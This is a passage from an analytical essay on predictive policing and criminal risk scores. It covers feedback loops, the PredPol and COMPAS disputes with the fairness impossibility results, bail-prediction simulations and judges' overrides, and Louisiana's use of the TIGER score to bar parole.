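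A model may also keep changing no matter how often it is retrained. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model when the error function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. If predictions strongly affect outcomes, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

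*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more encouraging result. If part of the target does not depend on the model, a suitable form of retraining converges to the direction of that part, even when the model's influence is much larger. In policing, victims' reports might be that part. But if some neighbourhoods consistently report a smaller share of their crimes, retraining could also converge on that pattern.

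### Los Angeles and Plainfield

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides the main field evidence on arrests. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013, and targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day an algorithm and a police analyst separately chose 20 squares on a map of a division, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had chosen the squares.

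The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days. Total arrests on the algorithm's days were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Inside the marked squares, arrests were about twice as high on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had chosen squares with more crime. Arrests per 100 reported crimes fell from 14.9 to 8.5 in one division and did not change significantly in the others.

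This is useful evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. It cannot show that either method was fair. Brantingham and colleagues accept that arrests might have been biased on both kinds of day, and they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest. The design is also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because it alternated between methods in the same places. On later days, the analysts would have had access to any records that the algorithm's patrols added, so a slow distortion could have affected the results of both methods.

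A simulation can follow the two methods separately for longer. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) did this for Baltimore and found predictive policing fairer and more accurate than conventional hotspot policing, although its bias grew faster in most scenarios. A short trial could therefore favour a system that does worse later. Unlike the Oakland study, the simulation did not find that the bias was specifically against Black neighbourhoods.

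In Plainfield, the feedback loop may never have started. The Markup examined 23,631 predictions from 2018 by PredPol, which later renamed itself Geolitica. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, place and shift, a success rate below 0.5%. This rate overstates how badly the software did, because it made about 80 predictions a day in a city with roughly one relevant crime a day. Even if every crime had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been only about 1.4%. A better measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%, still poor for a tool meant to direct officers.

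Plainfield officers visited only 129 of the predicted locations during the relevant shifts, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. We can therefore learn about the software's accuracy from Plainfield, but almost nothing about what happens when police follow its predictions. The Markup also compared predictions with arrests in 11 departments, and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. This suggests that predictions often had little effect on the records. The predictions could still be biased without a feedback loop, and an earlier Markup investigation found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods across the 38 jurisdictions.

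### Use and legal limits in 2025 and 2026

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-management product, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. Newer American systems also target drivers. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a Border Patrol programme that scans licence-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags vehicles for officers to stop. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page cited a report by the news site 404 Media that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police. If officers mostly search drivers the software has flagged, the records could have the same gap as those from unpatrolled squares.

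American rules on predictive policing are patchy. Santa Cruz, California, banned it in 2020, and Oakland followed in 2021. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires reasonable suspicion before an officer stops someone, but it does not limit where police patrol. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) reports that police use of AI is growing faster than the rules for it.

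Britain is expanding its use of predictive policing. Amnesty International UK, which wants a ban, found in 2025 that 32 police forces had used geographic prediction tools and 11 had used tools that assess individuals. In August 2025 the UK government announced a crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, predicting where knife crime is likely. It will combine data from police, councils and social services, according to National Technology News' *UK government to use AI to predict crime before it happens*. The Home Office has also provided £115 million for a national centre that will test AI tools and offer approved ones to all 43 forces in England and Wales, as Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) reports.

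British police must follow general data protection and equality law, including a duty to consider how their policies affect different racial groups. The campaign group Liberty wants much more specific rules. Its *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for mandatory independent testing, binding limits on the data police can use, and a regulator to enforce them.

The clearest prohibition is in the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban covers only predictions about individuals, so it does not apply to systems that forecast burglaries by map square.

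## Why a risk score cannot be fair by every measure

Biased records and feedback loops are reasons to distrust a risk score, but even a score built on perfect records would treat two groups differently by some reasonable measure if the groups had different base rates. Researchers proved this in 2016 and 2017 while trying to explain a dispute about COMPAS in which each side relied on a valid measure.

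### ProPublica's case against COMPAS

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of rearrest. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 a non-profit newsroom tested the scores in Broward County, Florida, where judges used them when deciding whom to release before trial.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the scores from 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial. They then searched criminal records up to April 2016 for new arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing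 court. They treated both medium and high scores as predictions of rearrest, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in these than in low scores.

For the 7,214 people whom the reporters believed they could follow for two years, the results for Black and white defendants were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
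| Rearrested (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Not rearrested, but scored medium or high (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rearrested, but scored low (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of those scored medium or high who were rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

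Some critics replied that the reporters had set the threshold for "risky" too low. But when the reporters counted only high scores as risky, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap had shrunk from 22 percentage points to 11, but the rate for Black defendants had gone from about twice the rate for white defendants to about three times.

### Northpointe's reply

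Northpointe defended COMPAS by pointing to its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome, shown in the table's last row. It was similar for both races. Other researchers found that calibration was similar too. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that police rearrested 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of 7. Any differences tended to run against ProPublica's charge. Police rearrested 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants with low scores, so a low score slightly understated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

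Judges and defendants have good reason to care about different measures. A judge sees a score and wants to know how likely the person is to be rearrested, which is what PPV measures. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares more about the false positive rate, which is how likely the tool was to flag them anyway.

Northpointe's defence does not hold when the scores are compared by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with high scores were rearrested within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that women with a score of 7 were rearrested about as often as men with a score of 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

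### Errors in the data and doubts about the formula

Researchers used ProPublica's published data for years before anyone reported a serious mistake in it. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) noticed that the two-year rearrest files included people scored after April 2014, whom the reporters could not have followed for two years. ProPublica had included anyone who had two years of records or was rearrested within two years, so people scored in late 2014 entered the data only if they were rearrested.

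This rule wrongly added 998 reoffenders. Without them, the overall rearrest rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who were not rearrested, and Barenstein found that the false negative rates barely change. If the extra reoffenders were spread evenly across races and scores, PPV would fall from 63% and 59% to roughly 54% and 50%, meaning that only about half of the people with medium or high scores were rearrested. The base rates would also fall, to about 42% and 31%, but the gap between them, which drives the dispute, would still be large.

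ProPublica's claims about the formula itself are harder to check. It reported that Northpointe's scores came from 137 questions and that the company would not disclose its calculations. *Man and Machine*, the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, says that attempts to reconstruct the formula indicate something close to a simple weighted sum, so COMPAS is probably much simpler than its place in debates about AI suggests. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) includes one such attempt and lists people with long criminal histories who got low scores for violence.

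The reporters also ran a regression and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after accounting for earlier crimes, later rearrest, age and sex. However, the regression sorted people into only three age bands, and age was one of the strongest predictors of the score. Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger, so age differences within a band, rather than a penalty for race, could account for part of the 45%.

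A separate regression in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) entered age as a number and included only people who were not rearrested. Before adjustment, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After adjustment for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. So age and criminal history do not fully explain the gap, although neither regression could include every answer that went into the score.

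### Chouldechova's identity

The two sides' measures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. If the tool misses a share FNR of those who will have the outcome, it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

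FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and only the base rates differ.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| PPV | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
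| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

At a fixed PPV, the group with the higher base rate has more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones. Those wrong flags are spread over fewer harmless people, so the group's false positive rate is higher. The rates can come out at 40% and 17% even if nobody treated the groups differently.

Any repair has to give up one of the equalities. If the court requires a PPV of 60% and a false positive rate of 17% in both groups, the tool can flag only 129 of the 500 future reoffenders in the first group, and it misses the other 74%. Chouldechova estimated that doing this for Black defendants in Broward County would raise their false negative rate to about 70%. If the court instead requires both error rates to match, at 17% and 40%, PPV has to rise to 78% in the first group while staying at 60% in the second. A flagged person in the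 first group would then be more likely to reoffend than a flagged person in the second. Chouldechova thinks matching the error rates may be the better choice in some cases, and notes that a court could pursue it by using a different cut-off for each group.

The identity also shows how the gap affects defendants. If everyone flagged spent ten more days in jail than everyone else, people who would not have been rearrested would spend an average of four extra days there in the group with the 50% base rate and 1.7 in the other. With ProPublica's rates for Broward County, Black defendants who would not have been rearrested would spend about two days longer in jail on average than white defendants who would not have been. Chouldechova found the difference even among defendants with few or no earlier offences who faced only a misdemeanour charge, so it does not come only from people with long records.

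### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's identity concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
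- People who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They prove that no method of assigning scores can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Calibrated scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Of ten people with a score of 30%, for example, three have the outcome, and the ten scores also add up to three. If μ of a group's N people have the outcome, and if x is the average score of those without it and y the average score of those with it, then

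(N − μ)x + μy = μ

With a base rate of 50%, this becomes x + y = 1. With a base rate of 30%, it becomes 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, and the only pair that solves both equations is x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone without the outcome must get a score of zero and everyone with it a score of one, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have other solutions.

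Neither exception helps a criminal court much. COMPAS is far from perfect, since its risk categories put defendants in the right order only about 64% of the time when ProPublica compared them in pairs. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions but don't guarantee it. The easiest way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, which doesn't help a judge tell defendants apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

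The theorem applies to estimates by human judges as much as to software. It holds regardless of what outcome is being predicted, how accurately that outcome was recorded, or why the base rates differ. Because it doesn't depend on these details, it can't settle which condition a court should drop, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation.

### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues set out the case for detaining everyone above a single level of risk, whatever their race, though they say it is unclear which policy is best in any given situation. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue more strongly that treating similarly risky people alike is often preferable to equalising error rates. The argument for a single threshold is that a society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. Any other rule that detains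 the same number of people jails somebody at, say, 20% while releasing somebody at 40%. Swapping the two would prevent more crime without jailing more people.

A single threshold generally produces unequal error rates. In the example below, everyone has a true risk of either 20% or 60%, and the court detains those at 60%.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| People at 60% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
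| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

The court knows each person's risk exactly and applies the same standard to everyone, yet its error rates look much like those ProPublica reported. The rates differ between groups because more of group C is at high risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A court holds two groups to the same standard if it treats their members alike at the margin, close to the threshold, but error rates average over everyone on either side of it. The problem can arise even when base rates are equal, if one group has more people at very high or very low risk.

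A group's false positive rate can also fall without anyone being better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start charging people from one group with minor drug offences. Suppose this adds 400 people at 20% risk to group C, and the court releases them all. The same 500 people are in jail and 400 more face charges, but group C's false positive rate falls from 33% to 22% because the denominator now includes more harmless people.

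This is a strong objection to treating unequal error rates as proof of a biased tool. It is less certain how much crime a single threshold would prevent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model on the Broward data to predict arrests for violent crime, then simulated detaining the 30% of defendants with the highest risk scores. This single threshold would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%. Compared with the single threshold, equalising those rates while still detaining 30% overall would have raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. Detaining equal shares of both races would have raised it by an estimated 9%. But these estimates rest on ProPublica's file for violent rearrests, which Barenstein found had the same error as the main file. The direction of the effect follows from the argument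 about swapping people, but I would not rely heavily on the exact figures.

Using one threshold also does not guarantee equal treatment, because someone can manipulate the scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official sorts Black defendants carefully into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, gives every white defendant a score of 20%, and detains anyone above 30%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the official detains no white defendants. Banks did something related when they judged applicants by neighbourhood and ignored their individual finances.

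Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had built a risk tool this way on purpose. But carelessness can have the same effect, and their own model ranked Broward defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS is therefore incomplete, because calibration shows that a score means the same thing in both groups but not that the developer used the available information equally well for both. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that very few validation studies of risk tools report measures of calibration. More accurate predictions would help. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, a more accurate classifier stays closer to the single-threshold standard.

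### Giving priority to false positives

At a bail hearing, a false positive can mean jail for someone who would have done nothing wrong. People who care most about this error do not accept that applying the same threshold to everyone makes a score fair. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the intuition that harmless members of the group with higher scores have done nothing to deserve those scores. It is little comfort to such a person that the tool was equally accurate about the people it flagged in each group.

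How much this matters depends on what happens to people with high scores. American federal courts use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to direct efforts to reduce people's risk of reoffending. Chouldechova points out that a high score there may bring a benefit, in which case the people wronged are those the tool misses. Even at a bail hearing, false negatives have victims. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. A range that wide suggests that the ratio depends heavily on how one weighs a crime against time in jail.

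The single-threshold rule also involves value choices. It treats every detention as equally harmful, although jailing a parent who is the only carer for their children does more harm than jailing someone without dependants. It counts only immediate effects, not what high detention rates do to a community over time. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that if detention did more social harm to Black defendants, this could justify different thresholds. American law would make that difficult, because courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to any rule that released a Black defendant and detained an equally risky white one. Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that leniency towards one group can harm that group, since most victims of violent crime know their attacker.

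I think concern about false positives is a better reason to reduce them than to equalise them. A court can equalise the rates by jailing more harmless white defendants, and it has to jail some more of them if it keeps the total number of detainees fixed. In the Broward simulation with equal false positive rates, 14% of detainees were people whom a single threshold would have released. Raising the threshold for everyone reduces wrongful detention in both groups. In ProPublica's data, moving the cut-off from medium to high scores lowered the false positive rate by 29 percentage points for Black defendants and 18 for white defendants. However, a higher threshold also means the court releases more people who are later rearrested. A court could also replace jail with supervision for some risky defendants, so that each mistake does less harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest both changes,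 and neither requires a different standard for each race.

### How far the dispute depends on arrests

Both sides calculate their measures from arrests, which miss many offences. Chouldechova notes that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the "false positives" in Broward County must be people who reoffended without being caught.

If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the difference in base rates overstates the difference in behaviour. In the extreme case, where both groups offend equally often, the theorem would no longer rule out a score that met all three fairness conditions. Northpointe's evidence would then count against COMPAS, because equal rearrest rates at a score of 7 would mean that Black defendants with that score were less likely to have offended than white defendants with it.

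Arrest records are more trustworthy for violent crime than for minor crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research finding that the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences matches what victims report and what people say about their own offending. They report rearrest rates for violent offences in Broward County of 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants, again from the flawed file. ProPublica found that COMPAS's separate score for violence also had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants (38%) than for white defendants (18%). Biased arrests are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The general score, which attracted most of the attention, also covers arrests for minor drug offences, so Northpointe's claim that it means the same for both races is much weaker as a claim about crime.

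## What happens when a judge or a parole law uses the score

Calibration and error rates describe a score, but a decision determines whether a defendant goes home or to jail. A judge can ignore an accurate score, and a law can impose harsh consequences based on a score designed for mild ones. The potential gains from following good predictions are therefore a separate question from what happened when courts received them.

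### The New York simulation

The strongest argument for algorithms comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 whom a judge had to release or hold. They trained a model on each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The model adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. In the main results, "crime" means missing court, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

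The team then simulated what would have happened if judges had jailed people strictly in order of predicted risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the figures from the version published in 2018. Jailing the same number of people would have reduced crime by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, judges could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime, but the city could not have had both gains in full.

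The gains are possible because judges released many people who were plainly risky. The model gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of missing court, and judges released almost half of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, and police rearrested 62.7% for a new crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges were most likely to make this mistake when the current charge was minor, and they tended to treat low-risk people as risky when the charge was serious.

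### Outcomes that nobody observes

A simulation like this has to release some people whom judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. This is called the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for people whom judges released.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of the 60 (20%) miss court. If the judge picked the other 40 at random, about 8 of them would have missed court if released. But the judge may have jailed those 40 because of something the records leave out, such as a relative's warning that the defendant was about to leave the state. Perhaps half of them would have missed court. A model trained on the 60 would then predict 20 missed hearings if everyone went free, when the true number would be 32. The model would look safer than the judge only because its training data left out the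 defendants the judge was right to jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing judges with each other. Which judge heard a case depended on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges at the same courthouse saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 people and a strict one releases 70. The 20 additional people the strict judge detains resemble some of those the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are on record.

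This comparison showed that strict judges did not simply jail the next riskiest people. Judges in the second most lenient fifth jailed more people than those in the most lenient fifth. They could have drawn all of these extra people from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges jailed an extra 13 people per 100 defendants and cut crime by 18.7%. By following the model's ranking, they could have cut crime by the same amount while jailing only an extra 6.3 per 100.

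The headline figures of 24.7% and 41.9% depend on a further assumption because they involve releasing people whom even lenient judges might have jailed. The team assumed that these people would have had the same outcomes as released defendants with similar records. They report broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about the information available to judges but not to the model. The comparison between judges is still more secure because it relies much less on guesswork.

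The team also tested whether judges' private information helps at all. They trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release someone, then simulated releasing people in order of that predicted likelihood. The model used only the records, yet its simulated decisions were much better than those of the real judges. On average, whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern made their decisions worse.

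A ranking based on predictions can also do better than a judge on one goal but worse on others the judge cares about. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a suitable version of the ranking reduced crime (including violent crime), jailing and racial disparities together. Bail suits this kind of test because the law limits the judge's task to prediction. In sentencing, judges also weigh punishment, deterrence and remorse, so the test is unsuitable, and the researchers warn against applying their conclusion there.

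The simulated gains were smaller but still substantial in 40 large urban counties, where the ranking reduced crime by 18.8% or jailing by 24.5%. All these simulations assume that judges follow the ranking, but Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that courts would use such a model as an aid and that judges might not comply fully.

### What judges did with the advice

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk people out of prison. In a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison and sentences were shorter, but reoffending rose slightly. Stevenson and Doleac assumed that prisoners would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so selective labels may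 make their results too optimistic.

Virginia's judges often overrode the tool, and its influence declined over time. They were more lenient than its recommendations in ways linked to a person's age, marriage and job. They also gave Black people longer sentences than its recommendations implied. Two people with the same recommendation could therefore still receive unequal sentences, because judges did not depart from the tool equally often or in the same direction for everyone.

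The strongest evidence on the score's use comes from the first randomised trial of a risk tool in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. When they saw it, they followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, though they would have reached many of the same decisions without it. False positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly between the two groups of cases, and this held across sex and race.

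A trial of this size could miss a small benefit. The main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of cases. If about half the cases were in each group, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone could shift the difference between the groups by about four percentage points. A reduction as large as New York's 24.7% would be about seven points, and the trial would probably have detected it.

The null result does not refute the New York simulation, because the two studies tested different tools. The PSA is only a table of points. A further analysis, of a setting in which judges choose between a signature bond and cash bail, found that the PSA's recommendations were less accurate than the judges' own decisions and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. If so, getting judges to follow the recommendations more closely would not help.

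Most courts that use risk tools use ones closer to the PSA than to the New York model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one tool in use that relies on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods is mixed, perhaps because the inputs are few and simple. In studies of more than 500 people, nine tools used at sentencing had AUC values from 0.57 to 0.75, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Values in smaller studies ranged from 0.42 to 0.82. These figures come from released people, so selective labels affect them too.

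Studies that compare courts before and after they adopt a tool show somewhat better results than the trial did. A review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They also find no sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools, which many lawyers had feared.

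Whether a judge should override a tool seems to depend on the judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether overrides add useful private information or bring back human mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of the 62 judges in the sample did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to how someone will behave. The sample is small, but it suggests that a blanket rule for or against overrides would lose some accuracy.

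### Twenty-one magistrates in Harris County

Judges may already follow rules of their own. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The county used to set bail for misdemeanours from a price list that started at $500. A 2019 legal settlement replaced this with prompt release for most people and individual hearings for the rest, such as people charged with domestic violence or arrested while on bail. At the hearing, a magistrate can grant a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or require payment before release.

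The study covered 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates between 2020 and 2025. For each magistrate, the researchers tried to reproduce the decisions with a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about things like age and earlier warrants. After removing the roughly 18% of cases that none of their good models could predict, they found a tree of at most five levels that matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. With the removed cases included, the best models matched between about 60% and 99% of decisions, depending on the magistrate.

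Different magistrates followed different rules. Age mattered for all 21 and the number of earlier warrants for 19, but the other useful predictors varied more. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of two magistrates gave opposite answers 94% of the time. Whether the defendant was Black was among the 15 most useful predictors for 12 magistrates. This is a reason to look closely at those 12, though race could be standing in for facts missing from the data.

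Manchanda and colleagues measured consistency by matching each case with a similar one before the same magistrate and another before a different magistrate. Similar cases got the same decision 76% of the time when the same magistrate heard both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates heard them, a rate the researchers call close to random guessing.

Agreement of 55% is close to chance only if the two outcomes were about equally common in the matched cases. Across the whole dataset, magistrates granted a personal bond in only 17.5% of cases, so two cases drawn at random would have the same result about 71% of the time. The study compares magistrates in pairs and gives the same weight to one with few cases as to one with many, which may partly explain why the 55% figure is lower. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either number alone, but some of it may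 reflect differences in the cases each magistrate saw. A model could identify a case's magistrate 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance.

The decisions that no simple rule could predict are the study's most useful evidence of what a score leaves out. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and found an explanation for every one. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two incompatible kinds of bond ticked. In others, the magistrate knew about events outside the county. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The PSA's rules would have counted the absence against him, but the magistrate accepted the explanation and granted a personal bond.

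The remaining cases depended on details that the court's data does not record. Two men faced the same class of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate granted him a personal bond. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate refused him one. A model that used only the type of charge would have to treat the two men alike.

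Manchanda and colleagues call all of this noise. That suits their aim of finding rules but understates the importance of the last two groups, because a magistrate ought to consider a reason for missing court and the severity of an assault. But a reason written on a form may not have driven the decision, and the researchers describe no similar reading of cases that their rules did predict. Those cases might contain just as many striking details that made no difference.

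The Harris County study shows that unrecorded facts influence magistrates' decisions. It did not examine what defendants did after release, so it does not show whether knowing those facts helped magistrates predict better. Its finding is therefore consistent with the one from New York, where unrecorded facts also led judges to depart from their usual patterns, and those departures made decisions worse on average.

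### A rehabilitation tool becomes a bar to parole

In each of these courts a judge could still disagree with the score. Louisiana removed that possibility for thousands of prisoners in 2024.

The state's tool is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with the corrections department, using a $1.75 million federal grant meant to help reduce the prison population. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), they used 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from the state's prisons. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica for an April 2025 investigation that the purpose was to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them large amounts of counselling, therapy and job training.

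Since 2018 officials had also used the score in parole decisions, as one consideration among several. In 2021 the board heard the case of Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years for drug and gun offences and had a moderate score. A board member asked whether the score might be wrong about him, and Allen said it was. The prison's warden praised his efforts, and the board voted unanimously to parole him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

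Under a law that took effect in August 2024, only prisoners with a low score may ask for parole. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, though some of them were not eligible for parole anyway. Calvin Alexander, who was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, had a moderate score and a record similar to Allen's. He had taken the classes the board asked for and had a hearing date in September. Two months before the hearing, officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible.

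Nothing Alexander did in prison could have changed his TIGER score. Most of the inputs are facts about a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and none of them covers efforts to reform. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses a risk score to automatically bar large numbers of prisoners from parole.

The score may have been as accurate in 2024 as it was before. Suppose 40 of every 100 people with a certain score would reoffend. If the state uses the score to assign training, the other 60 sit through courses they may not have needed, but if it uses the score to bar people from parole, those 60 lose the chance to argue that they are not among the 40. LSU put TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the 13-question form it replaced. But LSU did not say how many people with moderate or high scores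 had stayed out of prison, which is the most important figure for judging a rule that bars them from parole.

Engineers could add prisoners' recent conduct to the model, which would give people like Alexander some way to improve their scores. But the law would still let a group average decide an individual's case. To restore what Allen had, legislators would have to let the board hear people whose scores count against them.

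Supporters gave two main reasons for the change. Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, said that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. Governor Jeff Landry, who campaigned on the issue, argued that early release insulted victims and put dangerous people back on the streets. ProPublica found that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016, so it is hard to believe that the board was overwhelmed. The safety argument is more serious, because some of the people the law keeps in prison would have reoffended. But that is a reason to give weight to the score, which the board could already do, rather than to prevent the board from hearing contrary evidence.

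### How much of the fall in paroles came from the score

ProPublica reported that paroles fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. TIGER may not be the only cause of the drop, because Louisiana made several other changes at about the same time. According to a ProPublica follow-up in January 2026, prisoners now need three years without a disciplinary offence, up from one. The panel's vote for release must be unanimous, whereas a majority used to be enough for many crimes. Prisoners who are turned down must wait five years to reapply, up from two. Landry has also appointed five of the board's seven members. The state abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime came after 1 August 2024, but few of them would have been due a hearing yet.

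The follow-up's figures make it possible to separate some of these effects.

| | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |
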